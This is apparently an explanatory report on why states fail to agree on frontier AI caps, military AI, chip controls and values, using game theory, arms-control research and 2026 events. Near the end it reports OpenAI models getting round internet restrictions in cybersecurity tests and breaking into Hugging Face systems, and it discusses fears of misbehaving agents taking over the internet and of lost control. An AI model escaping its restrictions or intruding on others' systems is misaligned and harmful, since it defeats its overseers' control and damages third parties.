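# Why states do not agree on frontier AI limits, military AI, chip controls and values

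## What are the four areas, and what would an agreement on each look like?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by states to make common rules for a technology that a few countries build and nearly all use. Governments have signed many statements on AI since Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but they have agreed on almost nothing legally binding. The lack of binding agreement is clearest in four areas: limits on the most capable models, military uses of AI, control of advanced chips, and the values that AI should serve.

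### Models, chips and the countries that have them

Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike older software, which did one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as newer ones appear.

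Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it by hand. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Latecomers can pay less by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

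Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A chip that does a million billion operations a second would need about 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), while ten thousand such chips working together would need a little over a day. Training a frontier model in a reasonable time therefore requires a very large cluster, which is expensive and hard to hide.

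This is much of why people who design AI rules keep coming back to chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists the advantages: outsiders can detect large-scale compute, sellers can withhold it, regulators can count it, and very few companies supply it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia, a US chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

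The same index counts 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. No other country had more than one. Companies made over 90% of these models, so governments are bargaining over models they mostly do not own.

Chips are even more unevenly distributed than models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That 5% excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which make up perhaps a third of China's real total on Epoch AI's median estimate.

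Yet Chinese models are not far behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lag at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not use distillation and other means to follow closely behind American ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They conclude that any deal has to start with the United States and China. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests instead that Washington could regulate without waiting for Beijing, because if China advances partly by following, an American slowdown would slow China too. On either view, other states have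 little influence over frontier development. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that many of them depend on American or Chinese technology and would rather secure access to it than press for strict rules.

### What states might agree to

For frontier models, the obvious agreement is a cap on how large or capable models may be, or on how fast they may advance. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, have drafted a very strict one. They want to hold off superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24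 FLOP, so the cap would forbid training runs of a size that companies have already done. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A much milder rule could set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute, also measured in FLOP, above which extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act already does this without stopping anyone from training a larger model.

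Most negotiation over military AI has been about autonomous weapons. A person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that a remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator decides on targets and force, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that these weapons are unpredictable. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that it contrasts them with a bullet, which flies along a distinct and foreseeable path. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, including the duty to tell civilians from combatants, but the Red Cross wants more specific rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*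 (2026), it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A broader rule would require human control over every use of force that involves AI, though states disagree about what human control requires.

Chips could be the subject of two agreements that might involve similar paperwork but would have quite different aims. Countries that make chips, or the machines for making them, could agree on shared export controls, refusing licences for the same products to the same buyers. This would work against countries outside the agreement, and the aim would be to keep a rival weak. Or rivals could agree on an international chip registry, one of the ideas that the Leverhulme Centre describes, in which owners would declare what they hold so that each side could check the other. A supplier that signs this agreement has accepted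 that its rival will have chips and wants to know how many.

Values are the hardest of the four areas to turn into rules. An agreement might require every developer to test a model for bias against ethnic and religious minorities and publish the results before release. States would then have to agree on which groups count, what bias is, and whether a government may order a model to stay silent about some groups. Bengio and colleagues note that countries need room to fit rules to their own cultures and institutions, which is a reason to want few common rules on values. Chatham House sees values diverging even among old allies. Beijing objects to sorting countries by values at all. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman who called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and rejected "exclusive groupings".

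### Kinds of instrument, and the veto

Whether an agreement would bind states depends on its form. A treaty legally binds only the states that join it. The most relevant treaty here is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and states could add one on autonomous weapons.

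A political declaration records what governments intend, but a state that ignores it breaks no law. In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to protect the technologies behind AI and to set up working groups. The US government has used the term "super intelligence" since September, but according to Tseng, a footnote records that some signers say "artificial intelligence". An understanding between leaders can be even looser than a declaration. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that would work.

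The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by vote. On matters like these, resolutions are only recommendations, but they can still start talks. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025.

Export controls can be multilateral or unilateral. In a multilateral regime such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, supplier states agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies the lists through its own licensing law. A unilateral control is imposed by one state alone. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the newest American example, which requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if that centre would provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.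 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objects that affected states have no forum in which to challenge how such controls classify them.

A government can also make arrangements with its own companies. These are easy to mistake for international progress, but no other state is a party to them. For example, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that American AI companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of December.

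How a body makes decisions matters as much as what it can produce. The CCW's 128 parties work by consensus, so one country can block what every other country accepts, as Human Rights Watch points out in *UN* (2025). Russia was one of the three states that voted against the 2024 resolution in the General Assembly. The resolution passed anyway, but the same objection would have been enough to block it in the CCW. A state can also benefit from its veto without using it, because drafters who expect an objection will weaken the text beforehand. This is how negotiators arrive at what Chatham House calls the lowest common denominator.

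States frustrated with these negotiations can leave and write a treaty with other states willing to join. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), recommended this approach for autonomous weapons, citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The drawback is that states that object stay out, as the United States, Russia and China have with the landmine treaty.

### Why have international rules at all?

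Common rules are slow to make and limit states' freedom, so it is fair to ask which AI issues need them. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) identify four factors that give states a reason to act together.

- Cross-border externalities are effects on people outside the country that makes the decision. A company can train a model in one country and a criminal in another can use it to attack a hospital in a third.
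- Regulatory arbitrage is the relocation of firms to wherever the rules are loosest. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* warns of a race to the bottom, in which safety gives way to quick gains.
- Governance capacity is uneven, since many governments cannot test a frontier model themselves. Even Britain's first commitment to its AI Safety Institute, £100 million over two years, was less than the major private laboratories spend in a week, by Chatham House's reckoning.
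- Interoperability is the ability of national rules to work together. Where standards clash, markets split and safety measures can lose some of their effect.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, concludes in *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* that states should handle those four nationally or with less extensive international arrangements.

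The case for international rules is stronger in some of the four areas than in others. The factors favour an international cap on frontier AI, because a dangerous model could cause harm across borders and a company under a national cap could move abroad. Autonomous weapons are not among the nine policy areas, though they clearly have effects abroad. The case is weaker for chip distribution and for bias mitigation, the listed area closest to a dispute over values, so the lack of a world rule on either may be partly a sensible choice. States that want some agreement on chips might begin with how data centres check their customers, where the case for common rules is stronger, and leave aside who gets the chips.

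The factors measure only what states would gain from a common rule. A government may still reject a rule that benefits it if it expects a rival to gain more.

| Area | Where it stands in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | No agreed cap; US companies have promised their own government audits and internal controls | CNA |
| Military AI | CCW parties are to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, with no commitment that it will bind | Los Angeles Times |
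| Advanced chips | National controls; ten states have declared that they will cooperate in enforcing each other's rules | Tseng |
| Values | No rule that binds both the United States and China; even allies now group around interests more than principles | Chatham House |

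## When do rival states accept limits on themselves?

Two governments can fail to agree on a limit even when both want one and each knows that the other does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, explains how this happens, and one small example covers most of the explanation.

### A game with two choices

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint, such as keeping their models under a cap, and racing to build the most capable models they can. They choose at the same time, and no higher authority can punish either for breaking a promise. The payoffs below are numbers showing how much a state values each outcome, counting everything it cares about.

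| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

In the case where racing alone is worth 4, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a state that is certain of its rival's good faith does better by cheating.

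Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a state that races might lose control of what it builds. The state now wants to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better if the rival is more than 50% likely to restrain. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state gains by switching alone. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still race because each suspects the other will.

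Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about whether racing alone is worth more or less than 3, the value of mutual restraint. The two states may also value racing alone differently, and if either puts it above 3, both will race. A state that puts it at 4 will race whatever the other does. The other will then race too, even if it puts the value at 2, because restraining alone is worth nothing.

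Inspection can make restraint worthwhile even in the harder game. Suppose both states have agreed to restraint, and cheating is detected with probability d before the cheater benefits, in which case both race and get 1. If the prize for undetected cheating is 4, a cheater can expect 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. An honest state gets 3, so honesty is at least as good when d is 1/3 or more, and even fairly poor inspection is enough. If the prize is 10, the cheater can expect 10 − 9d, so d has to be at least 7/9. The more a government thinks it could gain by breaking a cap, the better inspection has to be. A later section considers whether inspection that good is possible.

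This arithmetic optimistically assumes that the other side can catch up after it discovers the cheating. If a cheater keeps a lead worth more than 3 even after discovery, no detection rate is high enough to deter it at these payoffs.

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains what makes cooperation between states more likely. The security dilemma is that when a state tries to make itself safer, it tends to make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, when both sides gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot from conflict, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Jervis added two military conditions, that defence has the advantage over attack and that defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second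 is hard to meet with AI, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps its owner both repair its own systems and break into a rival's, and the rival cannot easily tell which the owner intends.

### The future helps, up to a point

States deal with each other for decades, so a government that cheats today may suffer for it later. Cooperation theorists in the 1980s were optimistic for this reason. They argued that if states care enough about the future, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepted this argument but showed that it was incomplete.

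In Fearon's model, a cheater collects the prize until the other side notices and responds, and after that neither cooperates again. Using the payoffs from the table, and assuming each state discounts the future by 10% a year, cheating for a prize of 4 is worthwhile only if the cheater can expect to stay hidden for about 11 years. With a prize of 10, two and a half years is enough. Slow detection can therefore be enough to deter cheating, as long as the relationship continues. The model is less useful if the prize is a system that would let its owner dictate terms from then on, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate.

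States have to choose a deal before they can enforce one, and they rarely want the same deal. A cap at the level of today's best American model would preserve an American lead, while a lower one would erase it. Fearon treats this stage as a war of attrition, in which each state holds out for the one of two agreements it prefers, and both are worse off until they agree. States that care more about the future hold out longer, because the terms they will live under for years matter more to them and a year's delay matters less. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, with a discount rate of 10% a year, the average wait in the slowest equilibrium is one year. At 2%, the same formula gives five years.

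So a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. The claim that they are harder to reach is less certain, because Fearon's model gives states only two deals to choose from. Fearon concedes that when negotiators can compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no definite answer about delay. Still, Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* finds the same tension in real negotiations. It uses the conflict between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms to explain whether adversaries will talk at all.

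Fearon also identifies a problem with drawing lessons from past talks. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it. They may discuss how monitoring could work, sign something vague for other political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Researchers who study only serious negotiations will therefore find that states argue mostly about terms and seldom about cheating, because serious bargaining never began where the fear of cheating was too great. The many AI declarations with few obligations are roughly what this theory predicts when governments doubt that they could enforce anything stronger. They are weak evidence for it, though, since governments also sign vague texts when they do not want limits.

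### When a rival gains more

Suppose a deal would give one state a benefit of 3 and its rival 6, while each would get 1 if both raced. The first state would gain 2 from the deal, but it may refuse because its rival would gain 5. This is the problem of relative gains. Robert Powell, a political scientist, argued in 1991 that a state has reason to worry about a rival's gains, even without envy, when war would involve small enough losses that the rival could later use those gains to attack it.

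Under Fearon's stricter test, the first state in the example should refuse only if it expects its rival to use the extra strength to take more than 2 from it in future. If it just wants a bigger share, the problem is ordinary bargaining, which a better offer could solve. No division of the benefits can solve a true relative-gains problem, because the stronger state cannot credibly promise to leave its advantage unused. Fearon found that scholars had often confused the two. They had cited trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan as proof of relative-gains fears, but those disputes showed little sign that anyone feared military threats or extortion.

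Fear of how a rival will use its gains is more likely to block agreement on chips and frontier models than on tariffs. A government that thinks more compute now means military dominance later has a reason to reject even a deal that would benefit it. Anyone judging how serious this obstacle is should ask what officials expect a rival to do with its lead, because complaints about an unfair split would not settle the question.

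### Inspections that reassure and expose

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often cannot make restraint safe by inspecting each other more, because inspectors learn too much. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it has not. For a deal to work, inspections must make cheating visible enough that it is not worthwhile, while revealing so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or outbuild the other. Opening more sites makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more that the inspecting state could exploit.

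In the earlier example, if a state can safely give inspectors only enough access to catch a cheat half the time, the deal works with a prize of 4, because it needs only a one-third chance of detection. With a prize of 10, it needs a seven-ninths chance, so the deal fails even though both states want it and better inspection is technically possible.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow the other side's response. This is because perfect monitoring leaves a cheater no better off than a state that arms openly without a deal, while a deal saves both sides the cost of arming. (The states in their model can also adjust the terms to keep a tempted rival in the deal, which the fixed payoffs in the table do not allow.) On this account, governments that want a treaty should work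 on inspections that show whether a state is complying and reveal nothing else.

Their most vivid case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both concealing weapons and his personal security. The United States was trying to bring down the regime at the time, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

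Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in great-power talks between the world wars and in the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races and the Iraqi case account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races in which the trade-off appeared, not the share of spending that better inspections would have prevented. Politics can also change what states will accept. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) presents evidence that leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible, though one might expect them to wreck it.

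The technology affects how bad the trade-off is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. It compares them on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and when a technology is widely used, inspecting it also exposes many other things to them.

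| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections, but they also need fewer |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

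General-purpose AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. The same model can write a company's software and plan an army's supplies, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to find the military work would learn a lot about the company. Vaynman and Volpe caution that technology does not settle the outcome alone. Their comparison holds other things equal, but political conditions always differ in real negotiations. Still, the comparison suggests that an agreement has better prospects if it covers a narrow, recognisable part of AI, such as very large training runs, than if it covers AI as a whole.

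### Trading technology for restraint

Besides using threats and inspections, a leading state could offer a rival something in return for accepting limits. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up the most dangerous research and the leader shares less advanced discoveries with it. They take the idea from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb.

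In each period of the model, two states decide whether to do research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and might produce transformative AI, which wins the race for the state that finds it. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the other state starts its own research, the race resumes.

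In one numerical example, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Rivals need a middling gap to avoid a race when the stakes of transformative AI are high and the benefits of ordinary advances fall in a middle range. If ordinary advances are worth little, a big enough gap also prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up without one. If they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race. This last result is discouraging for AI, since companies and governments want better models for what those models can do next year as well as for any final breakthrough.

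Less intuitively, higher stakes can make a bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in their model, no bargain was possible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would accept, but the leader had too little to fear from a race to share its technology. Stafford and Trager also tested having the leader pay the laggard instead of sharing technology. In some cases this fails where sharing works, because sharing keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, while under payments the gap grows. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone and the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a laggard that foresees this never agrees.

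Some of these bargains hold even when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying. That is encouraging, but applying the model to the United States and China takes some guesswork. The model measures the gap between rivals in discoveries, while ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI models trail by six or seven months, and nobody knows how many discoveries that represents. Sharing, in the model, can mean as little as not restricting exports, but American policy on advanced chips has been moving towards restricting them.

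### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US race to build artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied to the broader case for racing to build superintelligence. They grant the premises of that case and try to show that they support a different conclusion.

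Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence depends on two premises, and that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race. They do not defend either premise. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, it would have to overcome nuclear deterrents and arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up or step in if progress were gradual. The second is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival.

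They give three reasons. First, a rival that expected decisive defeat might attack data centres or chip factories before the project could finish. The rival might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, but the project would be too large to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Second, the state could lose control of the system. A system that can defeat any army is the worst possible one to lose control of, and the sudden leap in capability that makes it decisive also leaves the least time to work out how to control it. Third, the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which might end the liberal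 democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both states restrain themselves, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains itself alone. (This reads the column player's payoff first in their table, as their text requires.) Restraint then has the higher expected payoff if the rival is more than one-ninth likely to restrain itself. They therefore think that imperfect verification would be good enough and that a treaty would hardly need enforcement.

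In another example from the same paper, cooperation requires much more trust. A US government believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. This government will build, since it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. The threshold in a trust dilemma can be one-ninth or nine-tenths, so a negotiator cannot tell from the label alone whether a treaty needs a little trust or near-certainty.

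A government can also believe that racing is dangerous and still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that put the chance at 1%, and expected to finish before anyone could attack, might prefer winning to a shared pause, and it would then be back in the prisoner's dilemma. The threat to democracy also matters less to leaders who already rule without elections.

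Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. The model has four possible results, one of which is the trust dilemma. In the second, both states think a catastrophe would be so bad that each pauses whatever the other does. In the third, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In the fourth, the only stable outcome is for both to race, which is most common when the two are nearly level.

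So Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds for some beliefs and some gaps. Roussel and colleagues think beliefs are moving in the right direction, and cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition. The more basic difficulty is that the model depends on what governments fear, which polls of the public don't measure.

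The result on near-level rivals could support widening the American lead before offering a pause. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead may lose interest in a bargain. No one has shown that any size of lead avoids both problems.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance their capabilities over time, while safety research improves at its own steady rate. The further capabilities get ahead of safety, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when that risk is low, but they pace themselves when it is high because racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in the trust dilemma.

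In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is better for both firms when the risk of disaster from racing outweighs the growth they give up. If racing at full speed makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half that speed, pacing gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. Faster safety research reduces the growth lost by waiting and, in the model, makes pacing easier to sustain. But if one firm is behind, it keeps racing while the leader stops and waits, which it would be hard to persuade a government to accept. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies and say only that they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

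Researchers disagree about whether rivals should know about each other's progress. Roussel and colleagues recount that an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, by tempting competitors to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm with hidden capabilities can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Stafford and Trager offer a way to reconcile these findings. In a race that happens only once, players use information only to decide how hard to push. If they interact repeatedly, they also use it to decide when to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation holds an agreement together. States that want to share information about their progress should therefore probably agree first on what happens when someone breaks the rules.

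*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the trust dilemma by another route. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 by counting deterrence and cooperation in its favour, and the matrix becomes a trust dilemma only after that change. This is a reasonable argument for cooperation, but it depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Katzke and Futerman, says that the effects of such systems on international relations are very hard to predict.

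*The Manhattan Trap* is also narrower in scope than its title suggests. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. They make an exception for superintelligence because building it would require enormous data centres that other states could see, and because no economy depends on it yet. But companies train commercial models in enormous data centres too, and each new model is useful as soon as it is ready. If superintelligence comes at the end of a series of profitable products, governments would have to stop the series, and they would face the same high near-term benefits that defeat Stafford and Trager's bargain. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that superintelligence projects will be harder to detect if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less compute.

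### What happens when people play the race

Simulation games use human players instead of equations. Katzke and Futerman cite Intelligence Rising, a game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) in which participants play the governments and companies developing AI. In the game, states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that, without an earlier treaty to protect their autonomy, these states could see the leader's deployment of radically transformative AI as a threat to their existence.

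The result is weak evidence for the first danger described in *The Manhattan Trap*. The designers decide how powerful the AI in the game will be, and players do not have to live with the consequences of a war, so the rate of conflict among them cannot be used to estimate the chance of war between the United States and China. Games are more useful for revealing moves that a two-choice payoff table leaves out, such as theft, sabotage or a limited strike on a data centre. They could also test the explanation that Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer, by comparing groups that begin with a treaty on autonomy with groups that begin without one, under otherwise identical rules. If the groups with a treaty fought less often, that would be some evidence that the treaty made the difference.

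## Why is there no agreed cap on the most capable models?

Governments that wanted to cap frontier models could start from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It covers limits on training runs, who would make decisions, what research would become illegal and what would happen to a country that refused to join.

### The strictest proposal

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council. Other states with influence over AI development could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect a coalition that includes both countries to be strong enough to bring in others, or to stop those that stay out from building dangerous systems.

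A limit on training is easy to evade if anyone can assemble a cluster in secret, so the draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each does roughly a million billion operations a second, so together they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the prohibition on training begins. They would need only about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where approval is required, so a small owner could break the approval rule much more easily than the prohibition.

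Better algorithms can make models more capable without extra compute, so the draft would also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to police. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The ban is based on how governments restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But AI researchers mostly work in companies and universities, and they need no rare material that a government could control.

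Members would first respond to countries outside the agreement with sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt its efforts, a provision broad enough to cover sabotage or an attack.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the drawbacks of their proposed halt. It might last for decades, until researchers had a record of several years of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). People could keep using today's models but would have to wait for better ones. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to chips. They think the scheme would be technically good enough if governments adopted it now, but advances in AI would make it less effective.

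Scher and colleagues accept the drawbacks of a halt because even a 10% chance of human extinction, which some experts estimate, is far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power. A government that thinks the risk is much lower has little reason to sign. They suggest that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and unstable deterrence, but those problems probably have less drastic remedies than stopping for decades.

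### The call for a slowdown in 2026

The milder idea of slowing down without stopping was tested politically in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 2 August there were 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT (Willison, 2026).

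The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted a way to slow down if that ever became necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both endorsed the statement. The companies had an obvious reason to want a government involved, because a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. States face the same dilemma, although the laboratories are competing for market share.

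An accident in July made the case for slowing down more concrete. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got round their internet restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Hürriyet Daily News reports. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in response. Pachocki then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his statement less than a week after OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

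On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called outright for a slowdown. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement, and that this had made progress much faster since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident, but were more capable, could take over the internet.

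Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access to its work that an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

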